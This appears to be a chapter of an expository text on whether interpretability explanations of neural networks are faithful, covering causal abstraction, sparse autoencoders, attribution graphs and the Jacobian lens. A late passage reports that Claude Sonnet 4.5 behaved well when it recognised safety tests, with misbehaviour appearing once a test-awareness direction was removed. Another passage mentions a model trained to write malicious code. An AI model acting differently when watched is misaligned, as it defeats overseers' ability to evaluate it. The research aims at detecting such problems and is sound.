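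If both relatives withdraw, however, the Shapley values correctly imply a fall of 1. The removal scores of 0 are correct if only the brother withdraws, but wrong by 1 if both do. Whether either set of scores is faithful depends on which withdrawals it is meant to predict.

Validity requires that training prepared the model for the altered cases. A removal score always agrees with the removal it measures, but it is not valid if the altered case is unlike anything in training, such as the applicant with a ten-year-old mortgage and an account age of zero.

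The same problem arises inside a network. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, two-choice questions about capital cities and picked out 12 neurons. Setting all 12 to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effects of zeroing single neurons also added up almost exactly to the effects of zeroing groups. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from questions about other countries, the preference barely moved. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, typically about 2.5 with deviations of about 0.12. The model depended on this nearly constant signal, and zero was far outside its normal range. A researcher who had only zeroed the neurons might well have concluded, wrongly, that they hold the model's knowledge of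 capitals.

These three conditions concern the model, and Madsen and colleagues call them causal faithfulness. The other two concern how people understand the explanation. Interpretation requires an accurate description of each variable. If a variable labeled "sports" also encodes gender, the explanation may perfectly predict the effect of changing it, but a reader will believe that only sports played a part.

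Coverage requires that the named variables account for enough of the output. Madsen and colleagues split the logit ℓ into a contribution φ from each of n concepts and a remainder ρ that no concept explains:

ℓ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ + ρ

An explanation might split a logit of 8 into 0.3 from the concepts and a remainder of 7.7. The equation then holds exactly and every φ may be correct, but nearly all of the logit is left unexplained.

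Madsen and colleagues use these conditions to argue that post-hoc methods can't guarantee faithfulness and that developers should train for it, as they did with their own language model, Steerling-8B. But ordinary training also supports some interventions. For example, a lender's network trained on applicants with and without guarantors can be tested on both without a special training method. The definition also leaves the tolerance and the coverage threshold open, and with loose enough values almost any model with named parts would qualify. A claim to meet the five conditions therefore means little unless it comes with these values and the list of interventions.

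### Matching an algorithm to a network

An explanation can also be a small algorithm that the network supposedly carries out. Under a standard called causal abstraction, the algorithm explains the network if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

The usual example is exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1. One way to compute it is

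(a OR b) AND (a NAND b)

where NAND is 1 unless both inputs are 1. Another is

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Exclusive-or is a counterexample, because two models can compute it through different intermediate steps and produce identical outputs.

To tell the algorithms apart, researchers swap intermediate values between two runs. On the inputs (0, 0), the first algorithm has OR = 0 and NAND = 1, so its output is 0. On (0, 1), it has OR = 1. Copying that 1 into the (0, 0) run changes the output to 1. To test the network in the same way, researchers run it on (0, 1), record the values of the neurons that supposedly hold the OR, write those values into a run on (0, 0), and check whether the output changes to 1. The interchange intervention accuracy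 is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output, so a score of 1 means perfect alignment.

Without swaps, a researcher can interpret the same neurons as implementing either algorithm. Suppose a network has two units, u and v, in its last hidden layer and outputs (u + v − 1) / 2. It computes u = 2a + b − 2m and v = 1 + b − 2m, where m = max(0, a + b − 1) comes from the previous layer.

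| a, b | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a unit counts as "on" at 1 or more, u computes OR, v computes NAND, and the network carries out the first algorithm. If a unit counts as "on" only at 2, u computes "a and not b", v computes "b and not a", and the network carries out the second. Both readings give the right output on all four inputs.

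If we copy u from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0), both units are then 1. The output should be 1 under the first algorithm and 0 under the second. The network outputs 0.5, so both explanations are wrong about this intervention. In fact u is the sum of the two readings. It gets 1 if a or b is 1, and another 1 if a is 1 and b isn't.

Swaps have an advantage over setting neurons to zero because they use values that the network produces, but they can still create combinations that it never produces. No input to this network makes both u and v equal to 1, so a defender of either reading could object that the deciding test was invalid.

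### Counting the explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation meets such criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation.

They first looked for circuits by running each possible part of the network with everything else deleted. Eighty-five parts computed exclusive-or perfectly. For each of these, they listed every way of assigning logic gates to its neurons that fitted the neurons' values, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 explanations in all. They also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched it under swaps. They tried only two of the 56 possible algorithms at that depth, and both fitted perfectly, in a combined 159 different ways.

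When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. The larger figures are underestimates, because the search covered only the sparser circuits. Among networks with any explanation, none had exactly one by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either.

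However, networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Large language models perform many tasks, so the problem may be less severe in them than in the toy networks. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that gave the right result. Combining any of these with all of the earlier layers gives a circuit for the entire network.

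These experiments used a simple matching, in which ranges of a neuron's values stood for 0 or 1. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if researchers may use any function, however complicated, to translate between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Roughly, a complicated enough translation can compute the algorithm itself. Most researchers allow only linear translations, on the hypothesis that networks encode features linearly. Causal abstraction doesn't require linear translations, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that it is uninformative without some assumption about how models encode information.

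### Does the problem persist in language models?

Two follow-ups in 2026 took the question to trained language models, where nobody can list every explanation.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, imagined two competent analysts documenting the same system for regulators, using the same software but different, defensible settings. The test system was GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, which had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" with the right name. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published work. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers performed the task and how many parts were involved.

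Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. About 48% of the statements located the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by their layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. The methods did better than chance, but two analysts using them could easily have reached contradictory conclusions.

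Circuits in different places might still carry out the same mechanism, and Bayat Makou and colleagues had found circuits with different structures that did the same computation. Mahale therefore compared what the circuits did, and found an agreement of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The circuits thus differed in what they did as well as where they were, but this weakens the link to Méloux and colleagues' result, in which all 85 circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Two circuits that agree only at chance level can't both reproduce what the model does, so many of Mahale's circuits were probably poor explanations instead of equally good ones. More than half of the successful combinations also used the same one of the four evaluation metrics, so the exact percentages depend heavily on the grid.

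Yavuz's second experiment, closer in design to the toy networks, used two-step questions. For example, a model asked to name the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King* must get from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, overwriting the neurons' values with those from the first step alone. Across three small language models, overwriting all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer (here "Simba") on 28 of 32 questions. On 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common each had this effect on its own.

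Such pairs appeared on 13 of the 15 questions where the model was less sure of its answer, but on only 4 of the 13 where it was more sure. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the finding needs replication. If it holds, someone who names the neurons behind an answer is less likely to have overlooked an equally effective group when the model was confident.

### Training a model so that the tests work

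Tests of faithfulness are hard to trust partly because they alter models in ways that their training didn't cover. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) proposed changing the training. They thought that neither of the established approaches, designing models to be interpretable and explaining models after training, had produced many successes.

They argued that models designed to be interpretable usually have only one readable part. A neural module network, for example, answers a question by writing a short program such as "find the players, filter them, take the largest number". People can read the program, but each step is itself a network, and nothing ensures that the "filter" step does what its name suggests. Attention weights have a similar problem, since they show how much each internal vector counts, but earlier layers may already have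 mixed several words into each vector. Companies also tend to use ready-made models and rarely have the staff to build special ones.

Madsen and colleagues complained that researchers keep proposing post-hoc methods that others later debunk. This has happened with input attribution and also with probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Probes have sometimes done as well on untrained networks as on trained ones. Madsen and colleagues accepted that a faithful post-hoc method might exist, but argued that nobody could recognise it without guarantees.

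They described three alternatives, all of which keep a general-purpose architecture. One is to choose an explanation method and train the model so that the method explains it faithfully. In early versions, a second network picked out the important words and passed only those to the predictor. Neil Jethani and colleagues found in 2021 that the second network often learned to encode the answer in its choice of words, which meant that it needed explaining too.

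Another approach is to train the model to write its own explanation. Madsen and colleagues considered this dangerous because people write the training examples without knowing how the model works, so the model learns to write explanations that people find convincing.

The remaining alternative is to make faithfulness easy to measure. In an erasure test, developers remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes more than when they remove other inputs. To make this test valid, they hide random parts of the inputs during training and still require the right answer. A lender, for example, would train its network on past applications with the account age blank in some, the income blank in others, and several fields blank in many. Blank fields, meaning "unknown", would then have appeared thousands of times in the network's training data. After training,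 a program can try many explanations and keep the one that scores best on the erasure test. Researchers have done this with ordinary language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2.

This removes only one of the objections to erasure. A network trained to handle blanks will infer the missing value from other fields. If the account age is blank, ten years of mortgage payments reveal much of it, so erasing the account age may have little measured effect even if the network relies on it whenever it is present. The two guarantees pose a similar problem, because when either one is erased, the other still covers the loan. A program that searches for the explanation with the best test score will also exploit any flaws in the test, so the winning explanation needs a second, independent check. The method also helps only those who can train or retrain the model. If the lender already uses a network, it would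 have to retrain it, and the explanation would be faithful to the retrained network, which would differ somewhat from the original.

### Is there one true explanation?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that there is a unique ideal account of a model's behaviour in terms of the structure it learned, which they call the "ur-explanation". Other explanations are faithful to the extent that their steps match the network's activations layer by layer, which is stricter than matching its outputs. In the network with units u and v, this standard favours the account that adds the two readings together. Each reading alone gets all the outputs right, but only the combined account predicts that u is 2 on one input and 1 on two others.

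In one sense, a network's recorded weights and arithmetic are already its true explanation, but nobody can read them. A readable explanation has to omit parts of them, and two explanations that omit different parts can both be accurate.

For the same reason, the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted conflict less than the totals suggest. Two separate circuits can each be enough to compute exclusive-or, just as either relative's guarantee is enough for the loan. Swaps in one group of neurons can have the effects that one algorithm predicts, while swaps in another group have the effects that a different algorithm predicts. These findings can all be true of the same network, and they conflict only when someone adds that one of them describes *the* algorithm the network uses.

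Méloux and colleagues treat different algorithms, or different locations for one algorithm, as incompatible explanations. But they allow that a single explanation may be unnecessary if the available ones predict and control the model well enough. They cite a dispute in which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that some interventions activate normally dormant pathways, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation was still useful for prediction and control. Both could be right, because an explanation can misrepresent the mechanism and still help people predict and control the model.

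Defining faithfulness relative to chosen interventions therefore seems to be enough for anyone who can name the interventions. An official who wants to know whether race affects a lender's decisions can state exactly which changes to test. If two explanations imply different results, she can make the changes and see which is right. She doesn't need to know whether the decision takes place in early or late layers.

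Passing tests is not enough for a safety researcher who worries about how a model will act in a situation nobody has thought of. She can't list the relevant interventions in advance, and two explanations that have passed every test so far may disagree about that situation. If there is a unique true explanation, passing more tests won't tell her that she has found it. But she can look for a case where the surviving explanations make different predictions and test that next. For a network with two hidden layers of five units, she would typically start with thousands of surviving explanations.

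## Reconstructing the computation inside a trained network

To describe the algorithm that a language model carries out, researchers first have to decide what its variables are. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, and some neurons in image networks respond to one recognisable thing, such as a car or a wheel. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) recalled that when his company Anthropic began studying language models, it found a few neurons like this, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

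Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network needs to record whether a text is about tennis, whether it is in Korean and whether it contains a DNA sequence. It could use one neuron for tennis and the other for Korean, and ignore DNA. Or it could give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

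| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 1 | 0 |
| Korean | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| DNA | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 now responds to all three features, and someone who watches only that neuron can't tell Korean from DNA. The next layer separates the features by using both neurons. To check for a feature, it multiplies the two neurons' values by the two numbers in that feature's row, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. On a Korean text, the sum is 1 for Korean and −0.5 for each of the other two features, so the final values are 1, 0 and 0, which are all correct.

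Features interfere with each other when they occur together. A Korean article about tennis sets the neurons to 0.5 and 0.87, from which the next layer recovers tennis and Korean at only half their strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel out and both neurons are at 0. Sharing neurons therefore reduces the error only if the features are rare enough. If each is present in one text in ten, independently of the others, the squared errors add up to 0.0165 per text on average, compared with 0.1 for a network that doesn't represent DNA. Sharing is slightly worse when each feature is present in half of all texts, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.5.

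This is a small case of a model that Elhage and colleagues studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022):

h = Wx,  y = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the features, h is the smaller set of neurons, and y is the reconstruction of x. Each column of W is one feature's direction, and training adjusts W and the constants b to bring y close to x. The matrix WᵀW shows how much the features overlap. In the tennis example, it has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls it the interference matrix, and its off-diagonal entries become substantial when many features have to fit into few neurons. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that the directions can all be at right angles as long as the model represents no more features than it has neurons. If it represents more, the directions have to overlap, and the model may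 still drop some features entirely.

The evidence for superposition in real networks is mostly indirect. The best validation in *Toy Models of Superposition* was that the toy model matches observations of real networks, where polysemantic neurons often sit in the same layer as neurons with a single clear meaning. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that its geometry would, so we shouldn't count on finding the toy model's neat triangles in a language model.

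### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers have to find the directions, and they usually do this with a sparse autoencoder. They run the trained model on a large body of text and record the activations at one layer. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, each record is a vector x of 2,304 numbers. The autoencoder is a second network that takes in x and tries to reproduce it by way of a much longer list, z:

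z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It computes a strength for each candidate feature, of which there might be 73,728. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, which are the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which makes every active feature cost something.

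Without the penalty, the features would be arbitrary. In the tennis example the three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0, 1 and 0 produce exactly the same activations as strengths of 5, 6 and 5. The penalty is λ for the first set and 16λ for the second, so training favors the description in which only Korean is present. The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too small. With directions of length 1 and λ = 0.1, the best strength for Korean is 0.95, although the true strength is 1. Some newer designs directly limit how many features can be active, and others learn a threshold.

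The finished autoencoder's features are numbered but not named. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. When there are tens of thousands of features, researchers use a language model to do this. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such texts per feature and asked for a short description. They then gave a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini the description, along with 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 that don't, and scored the description by how often this copy classified the texts correctly.

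Researchers can mislabel a feature even when its subject is simple. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) labelled one of a model's addition features as representing sums that end in 5. It actually detected that the model was adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The two descriptions were hard to tell apart because a 5 always came next in the example texts. They suggested that this problem must be worse for features about refusing a request, which can have dozens of gradations.

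Anthropic has found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would make these at most about 3% of the total. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which shows that at least some features affect its output.

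### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features leaves out how one feature leads to another, so it doesn't explain an answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built attribution graphs, which link the features active on one prompt to explain one output.

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and MLP layers, which process each word's position separately using units like those in the lender's network. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLPs. Like an autoencoder, a transcoder uses sparse features, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input rather than reproduce the activations it receives. Researchers can then run the model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs and calculate how each feature affects later ones.

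The substitute is not very accurate on its own. In an 18-layer test model, a transcoder with 10 million features led to the same next word as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the figure. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the transcoder's errors with "error nodes" and copy the attention weights from the original model's run. These corrections make the output match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right.

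With attention fixed, a feature s influences a later feature t by

aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the strength of s and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection between them. The influences on t add up to its value before the threshold. A graph has a node for every active feature and an arrow for every influence, which can mean millions of arrows for a short prompt. A program removes the nodes that matter least to the output. With the default settings this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and costs about a fifth of the explained behaviour. People then group nodes with similar labels by hand.

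In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised the answer from its training text. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying the name of a capital to activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to the answer, so the model apparently used both routes.

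The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model:

- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states.
- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.
- They ran the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed Texas and activated California in the Dallas sentence, the model answered "Sacramento".

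The swap is the best of these tests because it predicts a specific wrong answer that we wouldn't otherwise expect from the model. The suppression tests are less convincing because Lindsey and colleagues set the features to negative values, which these features never have in ordinary use, instead of just switching them off. This raises the problem of validity. Even the swap doesn't show that the Texas features they found are the only ones that matter. In Yavuz's experiments on two-step questions, either of two separate groups of neurons could often change the answer on its own.

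The method also turned up unexpected evidence that the model plans its rhymes. When the model was asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features or adding others changed the probabilities for the line's last word. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

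### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the rest is in the error nodes, which have arrows going out but none coming in, and nobody can say what they stand for. Ameisen and colleagues calculate what share of the influence on the output can be traced through features to the words of the prompt. In an example graph from the 18-layer model, the share was 61%, and the other 39% began at error nodes. The problem can be much worse on unusual text. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph therefore couldn't show how the model had recognised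 the request, which is what a safety researcher would want to know.

The graphs also don't show how the model calculates its attention weights. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the model picked that word over others, such as "visiting". The model picks "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" the first time. It does this when calculating the attention weights, which the method copies from the original model. Similarly, when the model correctly picks 1945, option B, from three dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

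The graphs normally include only active features, but inactive features can matter too. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the question is about someone well known. Explaining why the model invents a fact requires knowing why these "can't answer" features are inactive.

The features are also not always at a useful level of detail. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model outputs "during", and larger transcoders split the contexts more finely. People therefore have to group the nodes by hand, and two people might group them differently.

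The substitute may also reach the same result as the original model through different steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other from layer to layer in a version with a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer version merged these repeated steps, which makes the graph much easier to read. But if the original model repeats the steps, the merged graph is wrong about how it works. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both the substitute and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. This is acceptable for a rough claim such as "the model goes through Texas", which the team could test directly, but it would be a poor basis for predicting what happens twenty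 layers after a small change.

### Autoencoders with random parts

All of this depends on the features being real parts of the model's computation. Korznikov and colleagues first checked whether autoencoders can find features when the true ones are known. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and created artificial activations by adding together about 20 of these directions at a time. Then they trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

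When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder types reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the 3,200 directions, and one of them came close to only 3. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other types 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Each type reproduced about 71% of the variation. An autoencoder can therefore score well on reconstruction even when most of its features are wrong.

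Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues instead trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at random values. Adebayo and colleagues had similarly randomised image networks to test heatmaps. In one version, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values. A milder version let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or above. In another, the encoder's weights, which largely determine which texts activate each feature, stayed random.

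They used four standard tests: how much of the activations the autoencoder reproduces, how well the labels predict when features are active, how well a single feature detects a concept such as positive sentiment, and whether changing features can edit one fact about a thing ("Paris is in Japan") while leaving others alone ("People in Paris speak French"). These are their headline figures:

| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
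|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't establish whether an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They seem clearly right about concept detection, where an autoencoder with fixed random directions scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as a fully trained one. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

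The comparison is less damaging for the other tests than it looks in the table. The figures for reconstruction and editing come from the milder version, in which training could turn each direction up to 37 degrees from its random start (a cosine similarity of 0.8). Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle apart, so a turn of 37 degrees towards a real feature is a lot of learning. With directions that couldn't move at all, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to about 0.6. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7. So training does contribute something that the tests detect, though less than people assumed when they took high scores as proof.

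Korznikov and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper in which Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different dictionaries of features when they start from different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights). The features could still be real. If a model has a billion features and a dictionary has room for 30 million, two dictionaries could each contain a different selection of them. But the results on artificial data offer little support for this explanation, since most of the autoencoders found hardly any of the true features when all were equally common. In either case, a single dictionary is not the full inventory of features that enumerative safety requires.

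### Results on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team regretted measuring its progress by reconstruction and sparsity, because nobody could say how a somewhat lower error was useful. It learned much more from practical tasks. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, classifiers built on a few readable features generally did not handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes on the raw activations. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model.

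Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misbehaviour in the company's existing safety tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction representing awareness of being tested by taking the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this direction during the tests, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better at this than the direction from a single pair of prompts.

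The DeepMind team still considers autoencoders powerful for finding things that nobody knew to look for. Its examples are the discovery that models represent whether they know facts about a person, and the extraction of a hidden goal. But when researchers already know what they are looking for, building a dataset for it works better. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the approach.

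These replies are reasonable, but they make the claim much weaker. A tool for generating hypotheses can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as someone tests each hypothesis on the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas. But a tool that is often wrong can't be relied on to rule out hidden problems.

### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that doesn't need a trained dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. For each layer ℓ they compute the average effect of a small change in the activations there on the final layer:

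J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The average runs over 1,000 prompts, over positions in the text and over all later positions. A model turns its final activations into a logit for each word with a matrix W_U, so the scores

W_U J_ℓ h_ℓ

rank the words that the activations h_ℓ tend to make the model say. (The full method also rescales J_ℓ h_ℓ before multiplying by W_U.) Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of such derivatives. Averaging matters because a gradient on one prompt would mix what the activations generally stand for with the use the model happens to make of them there.

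In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while computing 3² − 2 without writing it down. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and "seven" in later ones. None of these words appeared in the output.

In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model said it. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". This result alone is not surprising, since they had chosen the directions for their effect on words. In a more informative test, they took the model's whole representation of a concept, obtained by asking the model to talk about it, and split it into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.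 Swapping it brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength. The large remainder must have some function, but it has little effect on what the model can report.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the reportable part to the "global workspace" of a neuroscientific theory, in which the brain makes a small selection of its activity widely available for speech and reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026). They had exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while Gurnee and colleagues were still revising their paper, partly in response to those questions, so the commentary was also a form of review.

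The lens has two advantages over autoencoders for explaining decisions. Every direction comes with a word, so nobody has to guess a label, and there is no dictionary whose contents depend on a random seed. In safety tests, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" when the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and removing them sometimes exposed harmful behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

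But the lens covers very little of the model's computation. The lens directions active at any one time never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and readouts from the first third of the model are mostly noise. The basic method handles only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary. A florist who wanted to know why a language model had refused her loan might learn that it had represented the concepts "florist" and "risk", but the lens could miss much of the calculation that connected them. It might also completely miss a deceptive plan that the model never has to put into words.

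### Full reverse engineering or practical tests

In his 2025 essay, Amodei compared the long-term aim to an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei bet that the full scan would arrive within five to ten years, but he worried that AI would advance too fast for it to matter.

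By the end of the same year, the DeepMind team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, argued for tying research to measurable tasks that stand in for a safety problem. The post gives several reasons why a near-complete account of a model seems far out of reach. Superposition spreads features across layers as well as neurons. Dictionaries leave substantial errors that show no sign of disappearing. Models compensate for damage, so switching off a part doesn't cleanly show what it did. Models also increasingly work through long chains of text and calls to other software, which an account of one output word doesn't cover. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, summarized him as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

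Not everyone agreed with the change of direction. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended Richard Ngo's argument about electricity to Newton and Darwin, and suggested that they would have accomplished little if they had pursued only what would be useful within ten years. The team accepts that some people should do work without a near-term use, but thinks that too many already do because they enjoy it. A more specific complaint, from a forum discussion of *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, is that if work on a model's internals has to beat simpler methods that ignore them, the work that survives will be whatever improves the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Such a rule could exclude work like the sport experiment, which improves no score but reveals something about how the model works.

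Anthropic and DeepMind disagree less about the aims of interpretability than about how reliable it can be. Amodei's target of detecting most model problems doesn't require a complete account of a model, just as a doctor can find a tumour without understanding every cell. The DeepMind team calls full reverse engineering one bet among several and doesn't want work on it to stop. But Wiblin reported that Nanda saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking, and Amodei's target depends on at least some reliability.

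As of October 2026, Anthropic's deadline is still ahead. Gurnee and colleagues' paper counts in Anthropic's favour because the lens detected several problems in fairly recent models. But they call the lens an imperfect tool that captures the structure only approximately and incompletely, and we can't infer how many problems it missed from the ones it detected. The DeepMind team's objection to full reverse engineering also still applies, since a method that leaves out over 90% of the variance is a partial tool.

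Both sides accept a test in which someone trains a hidden flaw into a model and other researchers, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Amodei reported that several teams found the flaw in such an exercise at Anthropic, some with the help of interpretability tools. With enough planted flaws, researchers could measure how often their tools miss one, though a flaw trained in on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

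## Explanations that language models write themselves

With attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens, people have to piece together an explanation from labelled features and single words. A language model can also explain itself in ordinary sentences, and many recent models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read these texts without special tools, and they are nearly always plausible. Whether they are faithful depends partly on when the model writes them and what they are about.

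### Reasoning before the answer

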